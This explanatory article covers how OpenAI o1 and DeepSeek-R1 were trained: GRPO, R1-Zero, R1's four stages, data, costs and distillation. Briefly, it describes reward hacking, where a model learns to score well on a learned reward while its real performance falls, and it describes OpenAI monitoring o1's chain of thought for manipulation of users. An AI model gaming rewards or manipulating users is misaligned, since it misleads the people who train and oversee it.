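# Reasoning language models after OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1: how the training was replicated and what transfers across domains

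## What did OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1 show, and what did they leave unpublished?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before giving its final answer. The American company OpenAI introduced o1, the model that made the approach famous, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which anyone could download. Both models solved competition problems in mathematics and programming that most earlier systems could not. OpenAI kept its training method secret. DeepSeek described its method but published neither the training data nor the training code. Many research groups have since tried to reproduce that method, usually with much smaller models. Their work provides evidence on whether the method works for other groups, and whether training in mathematics and code makes a model better at anything else.

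### The vocabulary, with one multiplication

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one of them. Developers train a base model only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well. Given "17 × 24 =", a base model may continue with the correct answer, 408, or with some other three-digit number. It may also continue with a second exercise, because arithmetic exercises in books and on web pages often come in lists.

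The chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. For 17 × 24, the model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408. Each line is easier to predict correctly than the whole product, and the model uses the lines it has already written to predict the next one. A reasoning model writes a longer chain, in which it checks its work and starts over. It might miscalculate 17 × 4 as 64, then write "wait", redo the step, and confirm the total with a second method. Chains grow very long on hard problems. The first progress update on Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a project to rebuild R1, reported that R1's responses in one large collection averaged 6,000 tokens, with some above 20,000.

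Developers can teach this behaviour by example. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they take a worked solution to 17 × 24 and adjust the model's parameters to make each token of it more probable. The model learns to imitate the solution, including its layout and any mistakes. If a stronger model writes the solutions, this is a form of distillation, with the stronger model as teacher and the weaker one as student. Some kinds of distillation also use the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each token, which carry more information than the text alone.

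Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need worked solutions. The model writes, say, sixteen responses to 17 × 24, called rollouts. If four end in 408, the correct answer, the training algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in those four and lowers it for the tokens in the other twelve. Over many thousands of problems, the ways of working that tend to precede right answers become more common.

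The reward in this example is verifiable, meaning that a program can compute it with a simple check, here by comparing the final number with 408. DeepSeek's models received 1 for a correct answer in mathematics or code and 0 otherwise, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. Such a reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it is crude. It gives full marks to a response that reaches 408 through two errors that cancel out, and nothing to a sound solution with a slip in its last line. If all sixteen rollouts are wrong, the algorithm has no success to reinforce, so training depends a good deal on what the base model can already do. An essay or a piece of advice has no single correct answer to compare it with, which is one reason to ask whether the gains from mathematics carry over.

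### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI released an early version of its model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The central evidence in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) is a pair of plots of o1's accuracy on a mathematics examination. Accuracy rises with the amount of RL during training in one plot, and with the amount of computation the finished model spends on the problems (roughly, how long it thinks) in the other. The second plot attracted the most attention because it meant that a developer could increase accuracy after training had ended. However, the computation axis is logarithmic. ARC Prize, which organises a competition built on visual puzzles, pointed out in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that accuracy therefore rises linearly only when computation rises exponentially.

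o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general model, on the 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). o1 averaged 74% with one response per problem, while GPT-4o averaged 12% according to the text of the announcement and 9.3% according to its appendix. o1 reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 responses, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. OpenAI first released o1-preview, in September, which scored 44.6%. The full o1 followed on 5 December, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model* (2024).

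These first results were uneven across subjects. On a set of expert-level science questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics and by fewer than 8 in biology. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some natural language tasks. ARC Prize found that o1-preview scored 21.2% on its public puzzles and took about ten times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model without this kind of training, which scored 21%. OpenAI did not say which subjects the training covered, so these differences cannot be used as evidence about transfer, that is, about changes on kinds of task absent from the training.

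OpenAI also withheld nearly everything else. It attributed the results to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and called the process highly data-efficient, but did not describe the algorithm or the data. The system card, a safety document that OpenAI (2024) updated in December, also attributes the reasoning to large-scale RL. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* noted that OpenAI did not disclose the models' size or architecture either.

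Users could not see o1's raw chain of thought either, only a model-written summary. OpenAI gave safety as one reason. It hoped to monitor the chain for signs of behavior such as manipulating the user, and argued that monitoring would work only if it did not train the chain to look acceptable. A chain without that training might contain things OpenAI did not want to show users. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Apart from a few samples in the announcement, outsiders had no o1 reasoning to study or train on.

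### Guesses about the method

Early guesses about how o1 worked involved more than a chain of thought and a check on the final answer. One was a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. It would mark down "17 × 4 = 64" at the line where the error occurs, whereas a check on the final answer shows only that there is an error somewhere. Another was tree search, in which a program has the model write several versions of the next step, scores them, and continues from the most promising one. Tree search had already worked well in chess and Go programs.

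Nathan Lambert, a researcher, proposed in *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, published in his newsletter on language model training, Interconnects, that o1 generated several candidates for each reasoning step, rated them itself and kept the best. This would also explain its high price. ARC Prize also speculated that o1 used search or backtracking while answering. In December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap for reproducing o1, still listed search as one of four components, along with preparing the initial model, designing the reward, and learning.

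By then Lambert had changed his mind. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he considered four "suspects" from a lecture by the computer scientist Sasha Rush: guessing and checking, process rewards, search, and learning to correct mistakes. He argued that the first and last could be enough, with one model writing one long chain and RL rewarding checkable outcomes. The plot of accuracy against thinking time seemed to contradict this, because it seemed to require a setting OpenAI could adjust, such as the number of branches in a search. Lambert replied that one could make such a plot by sampling many responses to each problem, grouping them by length, and plotting the accuracy of each group. This showed that the simple account was possible, but not that OpenAI had worked that way.

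### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek-R1 showed that a reasoning model could be trained largely with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek also reported difficulties with both step-level reward models and tree search, according to the survey *Toward large reasoning models*. R1 does not establish how OpenAI trained o1, although Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said soon afterwards that DeepSeek had found ideas similar to those behind o1.

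DeepSeek's release notice of 20 January 2025 described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" (DeepSeek, 2025). On AIME 2024, DeepSeek reported scores of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek used the 17 December snapshot of o1, which OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) describes as a new post-trained version, so its score differs from the 74% reported in September.

The terms of R1's release mattered as much to other researchers as its scores. DeepSeek published a technical report and the weights, meaning the trained parameters, under the permissive MIT License. It also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by distilling R1 into existing open Qwen and Llama models. It explicitly allowed others to train on R1's outputs. R1's chain of thought was visible, and a million output tokens cost $2.19 through DeepSeek's service, against $60 for o1-preview. Anyone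 who wanted long worked solutions to train on could now buy them cheaply or generate them by running the model themselves.

The notice also announced that "code" was available under the same licence, but Hugging Face's *Open-R1* (2025) stated a week later that DeepSeek had released neither the code nor the datasets used for training. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a public index of openness, found nothing specified about the underlying base model's data beyond a claimed total of 14.8 trillion tokens in Chinese and English.

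Two later versions of the paper filled some of the gaps. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version on 17 September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the review had added more detail on the kinds of training data and a cost of $294,000 for R1, on top of about $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek posted a further expanded version in January 2026. These versions describe the categories of questions and the training settings in far more detail, but they still don't include the questions themselves.

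Without the unpublished data, outsiders also could not fully resolve a dispute about how R1 was trained. In January 2025, the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs of OpenAI's models, which would make R1 partly a product of distillation. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI models, but acknowledged that its base model had been trained on AI-written text already on the web. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be entirely sure that R1 had not used OpenAI outputs. But he thought replications elsewhere had shown that the recipe was good enough without them, so the replications are also evidence about how R1 itself was trained.

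### The plan of Open-R1

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, launched Open-R1 on 28 January 2025 to publicly build the parts of R1 that DeepSeek had not published. In its launch post, the company asked how DeepSeek had collected its reasoning data, which training settings worked best for models of different families and sizes, and how computation and data trade off against each other. It planned to first reproduce the distilled models by generating a set of worked solutions with R1. It would then reproduce the pure RL training, which required new large collections of problems in mathematics, reasoning and code. Finally, it would train a base model with SFT and then RL, as DeepSeek had done for R1.

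The steps go from easy to hard. Copying needs only R1's outputs, which were for sale. RL needs problems with reliable answers, a training system that can handle responses thousands of tokens long, and settings that DeepSeek had not yet disclosed. The news list in Hugging Face's *Open R1* repository ends on 26 May 2025 with the completion of the first step.

### The tests, and what pass@k measures

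Five tests recur in this literature.

- AIME is an examination for strong American high-school students, with 15 problems to a paper and a whole number as each answer. The two papers of 2024 make 30 problems, so a single problem moves a score by 3.3 points.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 competition problems, many of them much easier than AIME's.
- GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that call for doctoral-level knowledge.
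- LiveCodeBench gathers dated problems from programming contests and runs the model's program against test cases. The dates help evaluators avoid contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a required format or length. It measures how well a model follows directions and needs little problem-solving.

Most scores are pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct. Since responses vary from one draw to the next, evaluators sample several per problem and average them; DeepSeek used between 4 and 64. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

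pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that a model solves 1% of the time looks almost unsolvable at pass@1, but the model has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.99^64) of solving it at least once in 64 tries. In a training step with sixteen rollouts, the model has about a 15% chance of producing at least one success to reinforce.

The formula applies to individual problems, so putting an average score into it gives the wrong answer. R1's pass@1 of 79.8% on AIME 2024 would imply a pass@64 of almost 100% if all the problems were equally hard for it. DeepSeek measured 90.0%, so R1 failed on three of the thirty problems in all 64 attempts. A model's coverage is the share of problems it solves at least once in a given number of attempts. High coverage does not make a model much more useful in practice, because someone still has to recognise the correct response among the wrong ones.

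These models and scores are all now out of date. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B* ranks that model, one of the six distilled ones, 139th of 257 on a general capability index, down from fifth of 105 at its release. The best score on Epoch's own AIME-style test is now 100%. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

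## How was DeepSeek-R1 trained?

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, from the same base model. R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning (RL) alone, without worked solutions. It became very good at competition mathematics, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages that alternate supervised fine-tuning with RL, using R1-Zero to generate some of the first examples. R1-Zero is the simpler experiment and the better evidence of what RL can do by itself.

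### The base model and the reward

R1-Zero and R1 were both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Its training text came from web pages and e-books and, according to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, included a great deal of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning. DeepSeek says this exposure allowed the base model to produce plausible attempts at a problem, from which RL could select. R1-Zero therefore started with some reasoning ability, as the base model already had a pass@1 of 15.6% on AIME 2024.

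Developers usually fine-tune a model on example responses before RL. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human-written reasoning might restrict what the model tries (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper). People often leave the checking and false starts out of their written solutions, so a model that imitates those solutions gets no examples of either.

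The prompt for R1-Zero described an assistant that thinks about a question and then answers it, with markers around each part. It included no instructions to check the work or use a particular strategy. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy reward depended only on the final answer, which a program compared with the known answer in mathematics and ran against test cases in programming. The format reward went to responses that placed their reasoning between the correct markers, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

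### How GRPO turns rewards into training

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm its researchers had published in 2024. For each question q, the model writes a group of G responses, o₁ to o_G, and each receives a reward r. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each response, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

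where std is the standard deviation.

In the 17 × 24 example, suppose four of sixteen responses reach 408. If all sixteen follow the format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out, so only the accuracy rewards of 1 or 0 matter. Their mean is 4/16 = 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Before rounding, the four positive advantages add up to the same amount as the twelve negative ones, with the opposite sign.

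If all sixteen responses to a question get the same reward, every advantage is zero. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong therefore waste computation.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare outcomes count for more. A single correct response among sixteen gets an advantage of +3.87, while each correct response in an evenly split group gets +1. The division raises the total weight of the question with one success from about a quarter to about half that of the evenly split one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticised this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* as a bias towards questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved. They proposed removing the division, one of several later changes to GRPO.

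The advantages enter the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ) ].

Here θ is the model's parameters, and π_θ is the probabilities the model assigns to responses with those parameters. E is an average over questions and sampled groups, and the sum with 1/G averages over the responses in a group. The ratio ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ|q)/π_old(oᵢ|q) compares the current model with the slightly older version that generated the responses, and is 1 if both assign response oᵢ the same probability. J grows as responses with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages become less probable.

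The min and clip terms limit how much one batch of responses can change the model. If ε is 0.2, for example, once a correct response has become 20% more probable than when the model generated it, a further increase no longer raises J. A limit like this is useful because DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them across sixteen successive updates, so by the last update the model differed from the version that had generated them.

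For R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which removes most of the limit. The ratio of the two probabilities may then range from −9 to 11, and since it can never be negative, only the upper bound has any effect. Guo and colleagues reported that a low ε cut off the learning signal from many tokens and hurt performance, and that a high one could make training unstable.

The last term penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model, π_ref. DeepSeek estimated the drift, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as

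D_KL = π_ref(oᵢ|q)/π_θ(oᵢ|q) − log(π_ref(oᵢ|q)/π_θ(oᵢ|q)) − 1.

This estimate is zero when the two models assign a response the same probability. If the current model finds it twice as probable as the reference does, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. The coefficient β was 0.001, so the penalty would be about 0.0002, which is tiny compared with advantages of around 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow the model's drift but did not keep it close to its starting point.

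GRPO requires less computation than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm it derives from. PPO usually trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written response. This is especially hard with long chains of thought, because the model may later discard what it has written so far. GRPO doesn't need this network because it uses the group average as its baseline. When DeepSeek compared the two on competition mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse at its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantages were therefore that it needed less computation and less tuning.

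GRPO's simplicity also has a drawback, because the method gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a response reaches a dead end and then recovers, training reinforces the dead end along with the recovery. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the *Nature* paper, told Science News that it was therefore strange to conclude that a model trained this way had learned something about how to solve a problem. He also doubted that the visible steps correspond to a step-by-step solution.

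### The R1-Zero run

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, or 512 responses. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, generating about 5.3 million responses. It described the run as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions, but its published inventory lists fewer than 90,000 reasoning questions for RL. This discrepancy complicates attempts to repeat the run.

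Over the run, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several responses raised the final score to 86.7%. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, reported a final pass@1 of 71.0%, and that number still appears in much of the literature.

Accuracy and response length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps. A response that hits the limit before reaching an answer earns no accuracy reward, so under the higher limit the model could earn a reward for chains of reasoning it previously could not finish. Part of the final score therefore depended on DeepSeek's decision to allow longer responses.

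R1-Zero's accuracy improved most on harder problems. On the MATH collection of competition problems, which has five levels of difficulty, it quickly reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Once the model solved the easier problems nearly every time, it could learn little more from them, as the GRPO calculation would suggest.

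DeepSeek's early attempts at RL from scratch, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful gains on AIME. These models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Larger models, with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, did improve, and DeepSeek advised other researchers to use sufficiently large models when testing RL from scratch.

However, one of DeepSeek's own results complicates that advice. DeepSeek used RL to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen2-Math-7B's developer had tuned to follow instructions. What a base model has already learned seems to matter as well as its size. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so RL improved a model whose training text could not have included o1's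 outputs.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek presented the changes in R1-Zero's writing during training as one of its most striking results. The average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and more responses contained checks, corrections and second approaches. In DeepSeek's best-known example, an intermediate version of the model was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and began again.

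The excerpt shows a restart but not whether it helped, because the first steps after it are the same as before and the printed text breaks off before an answer. DeepSeek's stronger evidence is a count of reflective words over the whole training run. Three people chose ten such words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and the number of times they appeared rose five- to sevenfold. Since responses also became much longer, the increase does not by itself show that the model checked its work more often per line.

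The word "wait" was almost absent from the model's responses early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became far more common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues attributed the growth in thinking time to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". But this last increase in "wait" came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit, and the published account does not establish whether the higher limit contributed to it.

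Liu and colleagues tested whether RL had introduced the self-reflection. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any RL, on 500 MATH problems and found that it already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero did so more often, but its responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. RL most likely made an existing behaviour much more common. This does not explain the large rise in accuracy, and the word "wait" is poor evidence of what caused it.

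### R1's four stages

DeepSeek built R1 to keep most of R1-Zero's ability in a model that people would want to use. DeepSeek tested each intermediate version (Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3).

| Model | Last training stage | AIME 2024, pass@1 (%) | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9 | 50.0 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on cold-start examples | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| R1 Dev2 | First RL stage | 74.0 | 63.5 |
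| R1 Dev3 | SFT of the base model on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| R1 | Second RL stage | 79.8 | 65.9 |

The first stage was a "cold start", a short round of SFT on a few thousand long chains of thought. To produce these, R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each question, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more solutions, using these as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, cleaned up the formatting and translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question.

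The purpose was largely to make the product more pleasant to use. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 usually writes "I", because DeepSeek believed users would find this more engaging. DeepSeek warned that the style might lead people to trust the model too much, and that the vivid reasoning mainly reflected DeepSeek's engineering. The fact that R1 sounds like a person thinking aloud is therefore not evidence that RL alone produced this style.

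The cold start lowered accuracy on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, to 59.0%, almost nineteen points below R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attributed the drop to the small size of the cold-start dataset. But programming performance improved.

In the second stage, DeepSeek applied RL to this model with nearly the same settings as for R1-Zero, which brought its AIME score back up to 74.0%. To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward directly to the other rewards. This reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language, so a chain with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.9 for a question in English.

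To test how this reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, language consistency remained stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and programming scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the small loss to make the reasoning readable.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used the model from the second stage to generate a much larger training set. It sampled several responses to each question and kept only the correct ones (rejection sampling). It also discarded chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Simple rules couldn't check the answers to some of the new questions, so DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to judge those responses against reference answers. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added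 about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, many of them from the data it had used to train DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original base model on all 800,000 examples. The result, Dev3, scored 78.1% on AIME, slightly higher than the model that had written most of its reasoning examples. The difference is little more than one problem out of thirty, but the score shows that imitating selected responses could preserve what RL had achieved. DeepSeek used the same examples to make the six smaller distilled models.

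The fourth stage was another 1,700 steps of RL, mostly on reasoning questions with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek added general requests and rewards from models trained to predict preferences only in the last 400 steps. It also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, from 1.0 to 0.7 because higher values made the text incoherent. The AIME score rose by 1.7 points, about half a problem. The stage mainly improved how well the model followed instructions and how often judges preferred its responses.

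R1 ended with almost the same AIME score as R1-Zero. On the 2024 Chinese national high-school math olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and R1 scored 78.8%. R1-Zero also did better on GPQA Diamond, with 75.8% against 71.5%, but R1 was much stronger at programming. The extra training stages did not improve R1's math performance overall, although the two models differ in too many ways to attribute specific gains or losses to any one step.

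### What was in the data

The questions for RL and the examples for the large SFT stage had quite different proportions.

| Domain | Questions for RL | SFT examples | Average tokens per SFT example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 17,000, plus 8,000 on fixing bugs | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 22,000 | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 15,000 | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 66,000, plus 12,000 on safety | 177,812 | 1,420 |

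Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the SFT examples and, because their solutions are long, about 92% of the tokens. Science makes up just over 1% of the examples. General tasks make up more than a fifth of the examples but about 6% of the tokens.

DeepSeek chose questions with automatic checking in mind. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily determine whether they were correct. All the science questions were multiple-choice, with four to eight options, so a model guessing at random would earn the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. The logic questions included brain teasers from the web and generated puzzles, such as ciphers and problems about working out who lives in which house.

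Programming took more preparation because the contest sites DeepSeek used, Codeforces and AtCoder, do not publish their test cases. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from them and had an earlier model write programs that generate tests. It then used contestants' correct submissions to remove faulty tests, and kept tests that exposed errors in incorrect submissions.

R1's training data included science questions, creative writing and role-play, so its results outside mathematics and code are not a test of transfer. Even R1-Zero's strong science score is hard to interpret, because DeepSeek's reasoning questions for RL included 22,000 on science.

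### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning

A learned reward model is a network trained to predict how good a response is. It can score an essay, which no simple rule can do, but its scores contain errors, and RL is very effective at finding them. The model being trained may learn to write responses that score highly without being any better, which is called reward hacking.

When DeepSeek trained with its own model for judging helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. For reasoning questions, it used no learned reward models to score either final answers or individual steps, because it would have had to retrain them repeatedly as the main model learned to exploit their weaknesses. This retraining would have required more computation and complicated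 the process.

DeepSeek took precautions with its reward models. To train the one for helpfulness, it collected 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the responses so that the reward model would not favour long ones. During RL, this model scored only R1's final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 labelled examples, scored both the reasoning and the summary.

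### Two methods that failed

DeepSeek also tried two methods that had featured in early guesses about o1. One was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. DeepSeek reported that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to determine whether a step is correct, because labels from models were not reliable enough and labels from people were too slow to collect in large numbers. DeepSeek added that a process reward model is prone to reward hacking because the reward is learned. It found such models useful for ranking finished responses or guiding a search, but thought the benefit during RL was too small to justify the extra computation.

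The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo also used. DeepSeek prompted its model to divide a solution into marked steps, and a value model, which estimates how promising a partial solution is, guided the search through possible continuations. DeepSeek then trained both models on the solutions this search found and repeated the process.

Text offers far more possible continuations than a game of chess. DeepSeek limited how many the search could explore from each point, but the search could then settle on a mediocre line of reasoning and miss better ones. The search also depended on a value model, and DeepSeek could not train one accurate enough to keep improving. AlphaGo's success had come from that steady improvement.

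DeepSeek gave no scores for either attempt and said that its failures did not prove the methods unworkable. The problems it described were mostly with training. It still thought tree search could help a finished model answer questions if a good value model was available. Those who wanted to reproduce R1 learned that they could start without either method.

### What the training cost

DeepSeek reported a training cost of $294,000 for R1, based on 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. R1-Zero, which was trained without SFT, took 101,000 of these hours, running on 512 chips for a little over eight days. R1 took 41,000, and creating the SFT data took 5,000. R1-Zero therefore cost more than twice as much to train as R1, although R1 depended on it for the cold-start examples.

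The largest cost missing from the R1 figure is that of training the base model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, or $5.576 million at the same rental price. That is nineteen times the figure for R1, and it too excludes earlier research and trial runs. The R1 figure also excludes the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, the failed attempts with smaller models, process rewards and tree search, and the pay of researchers and annotators.

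Such trial runs can use as much compute as the final one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model with up to 32 billion parameters, says that the theory of RL for language models is still too undeveloped to predict good settings, so the developers had to run several experiments for each base model. Even for SFT, they tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) on 256 chips each for 36 hours. Choosing that one setting took about 37,000 chip-hours, close to the 41,000 that DeepSeek listed for the whole of R1's own training. A group with a good base model and the right settings might repeat DeepSeek's final runs for about $294,000, but in early 2025 nobody outside DeepSeek knew those settings.

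## Can a small model learn to reason by copying a larger model's solutions?

A developer can train a smaller model to reproduce R1's solutions with ordinary SFT, without the RL settings that other groups lacked in early 2025. DeepSeek did this with six models, and the smallest beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics. Open projects later matched some of DeepSeek's results with public data. They disagreed about how many examples a smaller model needs, largely because they started from models of different strength.

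### How the copying works

The developer collects questions, usually ones with known answers. For each question, the teacher writes one or more complete responses, called traces, which include the chain of thought. A program checks the answers, as it would to compute a verifiable reward, and the developer discards the traces that fail. The developer then trains the student to reproduce the remaining traces in full.

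Training adjusts the student to reduce a quantity called the loss. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give its standard form in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field. For a question x and a trace made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

averaged over the training set. Here π_θ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and everything the teacher has written so far. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where the teacher writes something the student would rarely write.

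Suppose a teacher model working on 17 × 24 writes that 17 × 4 is 64, and then "wait". Most text would continue to the total instead, so the student model gives "wait" a low probability and the loss on that token is large. Training makes "wait" more likely, but it also makes the incorrect 64 more likely, because every token in the trace is a training target.

A teacher's trace gives the student more information than an RL reward does. The mathematics examples in DeepSeek's set average about 6,100 tokens, and the student gets a target for every token, while an RL rollout of the same length gets only one reward. The student can also learn from problems it would never solve by itself, where RL would have no correct solutions to reinforce. But the student trains on the teacher's text and later has to continue its own, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch by having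 the teacher score text that the student writes.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1, going through the data two or three times, and did not apply RL afterwards. Guo and colleagues reported these pass@1 scores, in percent.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
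| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored three times as high on AIME as GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%. It did much worse than GPT-4o on the science and programming tests, where GPT-4o scored 49.9% and 32.9% respectively. A very small model can evidently learn to work through competition mathematics without acquiring a large model's knowledge of science or skill at programming.

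Among the Qwen models, accuracy rises with size, but most of the AIME gain comes by 14B. Going from 14B to 32B adds less than one correct answer out of thirty. The students also differ in their base models as well as size. The two smallest started from math-specialised versions of Qwen, and the 70B Llama model scored slightly lower on AIME than the 32B Qwen model.

The 7B model was closer to the 32B model on AIME than a comparison of their pass@1 scores shows. Both scored 83.3% when DeepSeek took the most common answer among 64 responses to each problem. The smaller model's most common answer was often right, but any single attempt was less likely to be right than the larger model's.

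### Copying against reinforcement learning at 32B

DeepSeek also tested whether a 32B model could do as well through RL, without any traces to copy. It trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, code and science questions for more than 10,000 steps, with almost the same settings as for R1-Zero. The model wrote 512 responses per step, or more than five million in total.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
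|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on R1's traces | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

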